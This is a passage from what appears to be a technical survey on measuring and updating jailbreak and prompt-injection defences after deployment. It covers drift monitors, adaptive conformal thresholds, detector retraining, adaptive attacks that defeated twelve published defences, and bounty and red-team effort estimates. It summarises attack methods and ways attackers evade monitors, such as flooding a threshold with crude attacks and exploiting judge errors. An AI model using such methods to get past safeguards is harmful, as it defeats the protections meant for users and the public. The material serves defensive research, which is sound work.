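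These results are less impressive than they look because the change was so large. The stream went from harmless prompts to a collection of mostly harmful ones, which should raise the scores of a working classifier. Leong says the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. In one of the five collections, the monitor detected the shift even though the software had cut long prompts short, leaving only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts.

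In a small but more relevant experiment, Leong used 22 prompts with optimised suffixes that had made the classifier DeBERTa label harmful requests as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because successful attacks scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts. Llama Guard, which the suffixes did not target, scored the same prompts 0.78 on average, compared with 0.05 for harmless ones, and the monitor of its scores raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs. All 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they don't give a reliable detection rate. But they show that a classifier's scores are a poor warning of evasion, because the scores change less when an attack fools the classifier more successfully.

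A second classifier can help detect new attacks in individual prompts. Leong flagged prompts on which DeBERTa and Llama Guard disagreed more than they did on 95% of clean prompts. This method caught 37 of 49 suffix attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. It flagged only six of the 49 when random suffixes replaced the optimised ones, so meaningless text alone does not explain the disagreement.

Score monitors can also miss new attacks, or detect them slowly, when the attacks make up only a small share of prompts. In a simulation, Leong found that the KS monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only once new attacks made up 20% of prompts. A CUSUM monitor, which adds up small increases in the scores over time, could detect a 4% share, but only after about 930 prompts.

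Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can set off the same alarms. When Leong added code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations to the harmless prompts, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate was 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

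### How much harm happens before an alarm

The cost of a slow alarm is easiest to see in harmful outputs. If D is the number of attacks from the new family before the alarm and r is their success rate, then

expected harmful outputs before the alarm = D × r

The delay has to be measured in attacks rather than in all prompts. The table applies this formula to Leong's simulation and to the example that uses Persist-3's formula, assuming a success rate of 60%.

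| Monitor | New attacks as a share of prompts | Prompts before the alarm | New attacks among them | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 20% | 365 | 73 | 44 |
| KS | 12% | 1,421 | 171 | 102 |
| CUSUM | 12% | 88 | 11 | 6 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 37 | 22 |
| Persist-3's formula, margin 1 | 100% | 68 | 68 | 41 |

The simulation's delays leave out shifts that the monitor never detected. At a share of 12%, the KS monitor missed 45% of shifts, so the true figure is higher than 102. The same problem affects Persist-3 and SR-DKW, which missed 54.2% and 35.2% of new families in the main experiment. An undetected family that makes 500 attempts and succeeds 60% of the time causes 300 harmful outputs. Missed families alone would then cause an average of 163 harmful outputs under Persist-3 and 106 under SR-DKW. An average delay of a few prompts among detected families is therefore a poor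 measure of total harm.

The harm also continues until someone acts on the alarm. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and reviewers take two days to confirm the alarm and respond, another 1,200 attacks succeed in the meantime. That can easily be more than the number of attacks a faster monitor would have prevented. Retraining the detector takes even longer.

For the most dangerous requests, even one success may be too many. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.01%. A monitor that needs ten examples of a new attack can limit how often the attack succeeds, but it will almost certainly be too late to prevent the first success.

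### What a quiet monitor can show

A false-alarm guarantee applies only when nothing has changed. It doesn't measure how likely it is that a monitor that raises no alarm has missed a change, because that depends on how many real changes the monitor detects.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new family arrived this month. If Persist-3 detects 45.8% of new families and almost never raises a false alarm, a month without an alarm lowers that chance to about 12%. With SR-DKW's detection rate of 64.8%, it falls to about 8%. These figures assume that the new family is as easy to detect as the eleven in the experiment and makes up most of the recent attacks. A month without an alarm is no evidence against the arrival of a family that looks like a known one.

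Tracking the failure rate has a similar limit, because the alarm depends on a lower bound for that rate. Suppose reviewers label 50 recent attacks and none has succeeded. The lower bound is zero, so the alarm doesn't go off, but the 95% upper bound is 5.8%. A developer who had claimed a rate below 1% before release couldn't use this result to renew the claim. Renewing it would take about 300 labelled attacks with no successes, drawn independently from current traffic and including those that the detector missed.

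Even then, the result would apply only to attacks that had already arrived. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a risk monitor with a false-alarm guarantee but acknowledges that unpredictable shifts limit the safety assurances the monitor can give. The paper suggests that stronger assurances about the future would need further assumptions, such as a limit on how large a shift can be or how fast it can grow.

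## Updating detectors and thresholds after deployment

Once reviewers have confirmed some attacks from a new family, the developer can move the detector's threshold, retrain the detector, or do both. Moving the threshold is quicker, and one method for doing so has a guarantee that doesn't depend on assumptions about future attacks. But the guarantee applies to an average over many attacks, and it holds only if the developer finds out which attacks the detector missed.

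### Moving the threshold after every attack

In split conformal prediction, the developer chooses an acceptable miss rate α and calculates the threshold from it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep α as the target but calculate each threshold from a separate setting, α(t), which changes after every labelled case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

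For a jailbreak detector, error(t) is 1 if the detector misses attack t and 0 if it catches the attack, and γ is the step size. A lower setting makes the threshold stricter. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0095 and each catch raises it by 0.0005, so 19 catches offset one miss.

The average error approaches the target for any sequence of attacks, because the setting can't move far. If it falls below 0, the detector flags everything, so it catches the next attack and the setting rises. If it goes above 1, the detector flags nothing, so it misses the next attack and the setting falls. The setting therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates shows that its total change is γ times the difference between the target number of misses, αT, and the actual number. Since the total change is limited, so is that difference:

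|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

Here α₁ is the starting setting. This argument does not involve probability, so the bound holds even if an attacker sees every threshold before choosing the next attack.

With α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the average error is within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labelled attacks and within about 1 point after 10,000. The 9.6-point limit applies only when the detector misses fewer attacks than its target. When it misses more, the setting can fall only from 0.05 to −0.01, so the detector can miss at most 56 of the first 1,000 attacks, six more than the target of 50.

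A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold less stable. With γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers the setting from 0.05 to −0.045, and the detector then blocks every prompt until it has caught about nine attacks. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their main test, which forecast stock-market volatility with a coverage target of 90%. The ordinary conformal method failed to maintain that coverage for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage varied around 90% about as much as expected by chance.

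### What a correct average can hide

The long-run average is a poor guide to whether the detector will catch the next attack. Suppose every attack from a new family looks more harmless than any calibration attack. The first six get through and push the setting below zero, so the detector blocks every prompt, including harmless ones. After about 15 catches, the threshold becomes finite again and another attack gets through. From then on, the detector misses about one attack in 20, as intended, but only by blocking nearly all traffic.

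An attacker could also get a burst of attacks through by first sending many that fail. If someone sends 1,900 attacks so crude that the detector catches them all, the setting rises from 0.05 to 1, and the detector then flags almost nothing. The next 100 attacks can all get through, as long as the original threshold would have missed them too. Those misses bring the setting back to 0.05, and the miss rate over all 2,000 attacks is exactly 5%.

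For this reason, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) also reports the worst error over any run of a given length. In the burst example, the detector misses every attack in the worst run of 100.

A developer can prevent such bursts by never letting the setting rise above the target. By the same argument as before, the detector can then miss at most 0.05k + 6 attacks in any run of k, or 11 in any 100. This causes more false alarms, because the threshold never becomes looser than the original one.

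### Late, missing and one-sided labels

All of these figures assume the developer learns the result of each attack before the next one arrives. When labels arrive τ attacks late, El Halabi and Brandt treat the attacks as τ interleaved sequences, each with its own setting, which makes the bound τ times as wide. With a delay of ten attacks, 10,000 labelled cases give the same 9.6-point bound as 1,000 without a delay, and the limit on extra misses rises from six to 60.

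The developer could instead keep one setting and apply each label as it arrives, but this can overcorrect. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that a system can make several predictions before an update takes effect. If labels arrive 100 attacks late and a new attack family gets past every finite threshold, about 105 attacks get through before the detector starts blocking everything. The labels for those attacks lower the setting to about −0.95, and the detector then has to catch about 1,900 attacks before it lets any prompt through again.

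Some labels never arrive, and the delayed version of the method in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) discards any that arrive after a fixed number of rounds. If it were used for jailbreaks, the attacks that reviewers take longest to recognise would never tighten the threshold.

In the worst case, the developer learns only about the attacks the detector catches. Every recorded error is then 0, so every update loosens the threshold. After 1,900 recorded catches, the setting reaches 1 and the detector flags almost nothing, even though the developer has recorded no misses.

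*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) comes closest to solving this problem. Its method guarantees long-run coverage against an attacker who reacts to earlier predictions, even when the correct label is visible only if the prediction set contains it. However, the method requires every failed prediction to be detected, and a jailbreak that passes a filter gives no signal that the filter failed.

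Labelling a random sample of prompts avoids relying on what the detector caught. Skalse and colleagues propose a method that sends randomly chosen inputs to a person or a stronger model for labelling, and gets no feedback on its own predictions for the rest. Because the chance of choosing each input is known, the method can estimate how every possible threshold would have performed. For a stream of T inputs, it needs labels for about 1/∛T of them, or 1% when T is one million.

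If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, those 10,000 labels would include only about ten attacks. The coverage guarantee also counts harmless prompts, so a classifier could miss every attack and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of coverage. The guarantee also assumes that the whole sequence was fixed in advance, so it does not apply to an attacker who responds to the filter.

### Weekly retraining on jailbreaks from 2023

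When new attacks get the same scores as harmless prompts, moving the threshold does little to separate them, so the developer has to retrain the detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how long a detector stays effective without retraining and whether it can learn from its own classifications.

Piet and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from real chatbot users. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the other 3,000 reused 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten of these texts, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising vote count, and added a different harmful request to each. The dates of most jailbreaks therefore come from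 a model of popularity rather than records of real attacks.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on human-labeled prompts from the first month, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week, using the current detector's verdicts on new prompts as the labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, and retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better.

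Self-labelling works if attacks change gradually. The detector still recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, learns the alteration and is then better prepared for the next one. When it misses an attack, however, that attack enters the training data as a harmless prompt. In some setups this made retraining worse than leaving the detector alone, as these miss rates at a false-positive rate of 1% show:

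| Setup | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining of the final layer only | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Only the first row averages repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the miss rate stayed at or below 0.3% in every setup with human labels, so the detector's own labels caused the problem.

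Because self-labelling depends on gradual change, Piet and colleagues added a separate search for novel attacks, which they call active monitoring. It has three steps:

1. Select prompts that drew a harmful answer from the model.
2. Use a language model to separate the suspected jailbreak text from the request it carries.
3. Combine that text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and report a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds.

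They tested both methods on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that do not appear in the 2023 data. Among attacks that drew harmful answers, the weekly retrained detector caught 10% of AutoDAN and 14% of GCG, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. A developer who used the retrained detector's 0.2% miss rate as an estimate for these attacks would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of more than 400.

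Active monitoring can find an attack only after it has succeeded, and only if the same text works with many requests. Its false-positive rate of 1% is high for unsupervised retraining, so Piet and colleagues suggest passing its findings to human analysts. The whole study assumes that attackers don't try to evade the detector, and it leaves out attacks spread over several turns.

### Learning from one example

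Developers may have only a few examples of a new attack when they need to respond. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection one example can provide. The researchers used six attack strategies and assumed that reviewers can recognise harmful answers after a model has given them. A language model took one successful example of each strategy and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then used the examples and imitations to update a filter in five ways.

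Fine-tuning the filter worked best. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the training data included harmless queries from the same collection as the test.

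The share of the original risk that remained was 0.4% for the observed strategies and 6.4% for the variants, or 16 times as much. The variants were fairly close to the originals. One replaced a simple letter-substitution cipher with Morse code, and another added more examples to a long prompt. Since the filter had been given an example of each of the six strategies, the experiment doesn't show how it would perform on a new one.

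Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits harms that build up over many successful attacks. It may be inadequate when one answer can cause serious damage, or when malicious users find a jailbreak long before anyone reports it.

### Six updates to a commercial guardrail

More recent systems automate much of this work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. A security team confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, and the system retrains the guardrail from its base model on the data kept from every round so far.

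An update takes 16 to 24 hours with the system, including about two hours of human work, and 40 to 90 hours by hand. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and 60% succeed, 400 attacks succeed during a 16-hour update and 2,250 during a 90-hour one. These figures exclude attacks made before the team noticed the threat. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

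Ming and colleagues report results for six of the threats, three jailbreak methods and three harmful topics that the guardrail's training had not covered. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed attacks and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese (method) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
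| False territorial claims (topic) | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm (topic) | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling (topic) | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play (method) | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation (method) | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted but helped much less against later ones. Five updates against other threats raised the score for mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the update targeting it added another 28. The scores before each update are probably lower than they would be for a typical new threat, because the team noticed these threats when they got past the guardrail in use.

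An F1 score also doesn't show whether a guardrail's errors are missed attacks or blocked harmless prompts. The original guardrail caught 97.4% of role-play attacks but blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts. After its update, it caught about the same share of attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless prompts.

Protection did carry over to other versions of the same methods. Ming and colleagues recreated a published attack for each of the three methods and kept these attacks out of training. The final guardrail scored 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 on them, compared with 74.8, 82.2 and 71.5 for the original guardrail.

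Updates that start automatically can miss threats that look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) detects prompts that look unlike its training data and retrains on them. In its tests, this took a median of two update steps per attack. But when Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on the six threats, neither kind of misinformation triggered an update, so the system never learned to block them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead takes new examples from published datasets and research, so it can learn only from attacks that are already public.

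### Testing the repaired detector

Every update needs a new risk estimate, because the old one describes a detector that is no longer in use. The new estimate can't come from the attacks that prompted the update. Suppose a developer finds 40 missed attacks and retrains the detector until it catches all of them. Catching 40 out of 40 fresh attacks would put the miss rate below about 7.2% with 95% confidence. But a detector that had only memorised the 40 prompts it was retrained on would also catch all of them, so this result can't be used to estimate how often the detector will miss new attacks.

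The developer therefore has to keep some examples of the new family out of training. With 100 independent examples, using 60 for the repair and 40 for the test gives the 7.2% bound if the detector catches all 40. A 1% bound would still take 299 test examples with no misses. A language model can write thousands of imitations in an hour, but if they all copy one example, those in the test will closely resemble those in the training data.

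The threshold also needs to be recalibrated after the detector is retrained. Retraining changes the scores, so a threshold that caught 95% of attacks before the update may catch more or fewer afterwards. To recalibrate, the developer can use the new detector to score both old calibration attacks and new attacks, provided none of them were used in the retraining.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) follow these rules in *SHIFT-JEV* for language models that choose from a fixed set of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. They use one half of the calibration data to propose thresholds and the other half to certify them, and they certify new thresholds after each update. They keep an update only if it improves results on held-out examples by a statistically significant amount and lowers accuracy on earlier data by at most five percentage points.

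The five-point limit matters because an update that improves detection of one family can harm detection of others, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues changed MTK's references. Sangfor's system similarly bars any update that lowers an earlier threat's F1 score by more than five points. Each update is compared only with the previous version, so the rule would allow a loss of 25 points over five updates. In practice, the score for classical Chinese fell by less than half a point over the next five updates.

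Reusing a test also weakens it. Suppose a developer requires zero misses on 300 attacks and keeps retraining until a version passes. If 20 versions each truly miss 1% of attacks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, compared with 5% for a single version. At Sangfor, the first retrained version for classical Chinese scored 92.7, below the 95 required for release, and after further training it scored 96.7. If both scores came from the same test set, the second is slightly too high, because the first score had already influenced the training.

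Piet and colleagues avoid the most direct form of this problem by testing each week's detector on the following week's prompts before training on them. But each test measures the previous version, because the newest detector has already trained on the latest prompts. Most of their jailbreaks also reuse 76 texts, so many of the following week's attacks contain wording from the detector's training data. A low miss rate on those prompts is good evidence that the detector catches jailbreaks still in circulation, but weak evidence that it would catch one with a new text.

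## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector. Real attackers can try a system, see what it blocks and change their method, so the attacks a developer faces depend on the defence. Ordinary drift, such as the rise in essay requests when a school year starts, would be the same whichever filter the developer used.

Because of this dependence, a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. AttentionSwitch, for example, let through about three times as many PAIR prompts once PAIR could revise them against the defended models.

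### The average and the worst case

The risk R(Q) is an average over a fixed distribution of attacks. Against an adaptive attacker, the more relevant figure is the success rate of the best attack within reach:

adaptive risk = the maximum of r(a) over all attacks a that fit the attacker's budget

Here r(a) is the success rate of attack a, and the budget can be measured in attempts, hours or dollars. The robust bounds for unseen families also consider the worst case, but only over shifts the developer has described in advance.

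Suppose there are 20 attack families. Nineteen succeed 2% of the time and one succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who picks a family at random succeeds

(19 × 2% + 80%) / 20 = 5.9%

of the time, while an attacker who knows the weak spot succeeds 80% of the time.

In this example, an attacker can find the most effective family with 100 attempts, five with each family. The 80% family will succeed about four times out of five, and each of the others will most likely fail all five times. If the attacker then makes another 900 attempts with the best family, about 726 of the 1,000 attempts will succeed, whereas a developer who relied on the average would have predicted 59.

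Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. If one defence stops the 19 weaker families completely, the average falls to 4% but the adaptive risk stays at 80%. If another only cuts the strongest family's success rate from 80% to 50%, the average is 4.4% and the adaptive risk is 50%. A developer who compared averages would choose the first defence, even though its adaptive risk is higher.

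### What a successful or failed search proves

A working attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Suppose a tester tries hundreds of attacks and runs the best one on 50 new requests, where it succeeds on 40. With 95% confidence, that attack succeeds on at least about 68% of such requests, so the worst-case rate is at least that high. The requests have to be new because the best result out of several hundred is probably partly due to luck.

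A failed search gives no upper bound unless the developer can say how likely the search was to find an attack that exists. For example, the *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI had collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on four models. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity.

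If we treat the draw as uniform, then by the rule of three, universal jailbreaks make up at most 0.3% of the 100 million combinations. That still allows for up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an adaptive attacker needs to find only one of them.

Skilled attackers also don't choose combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system to test it). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer's combinations also failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence of their robustness than the random search alone.

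The judge's errors make a failed search harder to interpret. In FAR.AI's checks, the judge missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. If those rates held for every combination, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold.

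### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Those rates usually came from weak search programs or static evaluations, which use a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

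For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Three of their methods were automated and the fourth used human attackers. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising attempts. The table gives the best automated result for each defence. Where the researchers tested a defence with several models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

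| Defence | How it works | Tested against | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective instructions | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
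| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a secret check | Prompt injection | Over 80% |
| MELON | Uses a secret check | Prompt injection | 89% |

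The static attack on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 0% of the time, both without a defence and with each of the seven defences tested. The researchers' adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% with one. A developer who had only the static results could not have told which defences helped, or whether any did.

Some of the defences helped. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. That median excludes failed searches, so the real increase in effort was larger. But with PIGuard, the model completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

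Knowing how a defence works can help the attacker. Against MELON with the model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with full information.

Adaptive tests can also overstate risk, because a program that tries to raise its score may exploit the judge's mistakes. In the StruQ test, the attacking program found a way to score highly without really defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Such checks matter because a judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate on answers that an attacker has selected for high scores.

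### What people found that the search missed

The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most submissions failed. When GPT-5 Mini used Prompt Sandwiching as a defence, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model's settings. But participants defeated every challenge, so the average submission was a poor measure of what the best participant could do.

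The average success rate was also a poor measure of the defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how often they submitted. Nasr and colleagues warn that an average over participants of very different skill can be misleading.

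The participants and the automated search attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but the search, with up to 800 queries each time, succeeded in only 69% and missed a working attack in the other nine.

If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a working attack exists, and the search misses 31% of such attacks, a failed search lowers that chance to about 24%. The exact figure depends on the comparison, which favoured the participants because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario while the search had one run.

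### How far the twelve results reach

Nasr and colleagues chose the defences themselves, so the table doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. The rates are not comparable across defences either, because the researchers followed each original paper's test and used different attacks. Model Armor's 90% rate therefore doesn't mean that it is safer than RPO, which had a 98% rate.

The attackers also had generous resources, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. Against the filters, the attackers' search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outside attacker may not see. The results are good lower bounds on what a well-resourced attacker can do, but they don't show how many real attackers would do as well.

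They left out one group of defences, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions then can't change the plan, so the attacks would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This guarantee comes from the system's design rather than from a failed search for attacks, but the design limits what the system can do. The approach is hard to apply to jailbreaks because the attacker is the user, and the model has to read the user's request before it can plan anything.

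### Adaptive tests of newer systems

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and three judges voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all of those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each failure.

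GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's tests, but those tests deliberately left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, mounted stronger attacks before launch. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks it learned of, which may partly explain the model's later good result in FAR.AI's tests.

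OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. It reports using more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours of computing time and says it will keep searching while the model is in use. It retests the system after fixing each reported attack. A successful retest is evidence that the fix works on that attack, but the institute found a new attack in every round, so another round might well have found one too.

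Outside testers cannot always confirm that a company's fix worked. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for the earlier model GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the average, but the risk from an adaptive attacker depends on how the other 8.5% are distributed. If they were spread thinly over many attacks, no single attack would be reliable. If they came from one attack in twelve that always worked, an adaptive attacker would use that attack and succeed every time, unless another layer of the defence intervened. The figure covers refusals by the model alone, without the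 separate classifiers that OpenAI adds. OpenAI cites internal and external jailbreak testing, as well as offline tests, to support its broader claim that Astra is more robust.

### A search for the wrong kind of success

The results of jailbreak testing depend heavily on what testers are looking for, as Claude Fable 5 shows. Before its launch on June 9, 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

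Three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic considers this a minor bypass because weaker models could do the same.

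The bypass doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the testers reported on universal jailbreaks and this one was narrow. But the absence of a universal jailbreak didn't rule out narrower ones, and this one appeared within days. People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic also rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch.

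Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. That percentage is a detection rate for one known technique. Anthropic says full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

### Measuring effort instead of probability

If a determined enough attacker will always succeed, the probability of success is a poor measure of how well a system is defended. Some testers therefore measure how much time or money an attack takes.

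Experts at the UK AI Security Institute have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For biological misuse, this took them 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. Defences also differ between topics. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the time for biological misuse at five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

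These times are useful for comparing systems that differ greatly, but a single time gives a very imprecise estimate of the average. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work. If one expert succeeds after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 to 280 hours. Repeating the test with several experts who don't share their findings would narrow this range.

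Bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, draw more hours of attack attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty for attacks on Anthropic's filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to ten test questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies on participants' own reports.

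If a search of that length finds no universal jailbreak, the rule of three puts the rate at no more than 3 per 4,720 hours, or one every 1,570 hours. At the low end of the interval, the limit is one every 1,080 hours. Both figures assume that every hour has the same chance of success, which is unlikely. A hundred people who each spend 47 hours may never find an attack that one specialist would find after 1,000 hours of building on earlier failures.

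The bound also allows for many discoveries after release. At a rate of one universal jailbreak every 1,570 hours, 50,000 hours of public attacks on the system would produce about 32.

Effort estimates also depend on what counts as success. In the later tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants had eight target questions, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute instead requires accuracy close to that of an unprotected model. A partial jailbreak could count in one test but not the other, so developers can't directly compare the hours of effort from each.

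FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably need more than $14,000 to find one. These amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses it to search at random. A more effective method could find a jailbreak for less than $14,000.

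### Turning effort into risk

The fact that an attack takes seven hours doesn't show how much harm will follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. It also recommends giving testers extra advantages, because real attackers may try much harder than testers do.

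Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to make the connection. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. It has four main steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
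2. Testers try to get answers and record how much time they spend evading the safeguards.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans, then extends the results to larger numbers of requests.
4. A model combines this extra time with estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and calculates the risk.

The model's formula is

expected yearly damage = a × D × E[p(T)]

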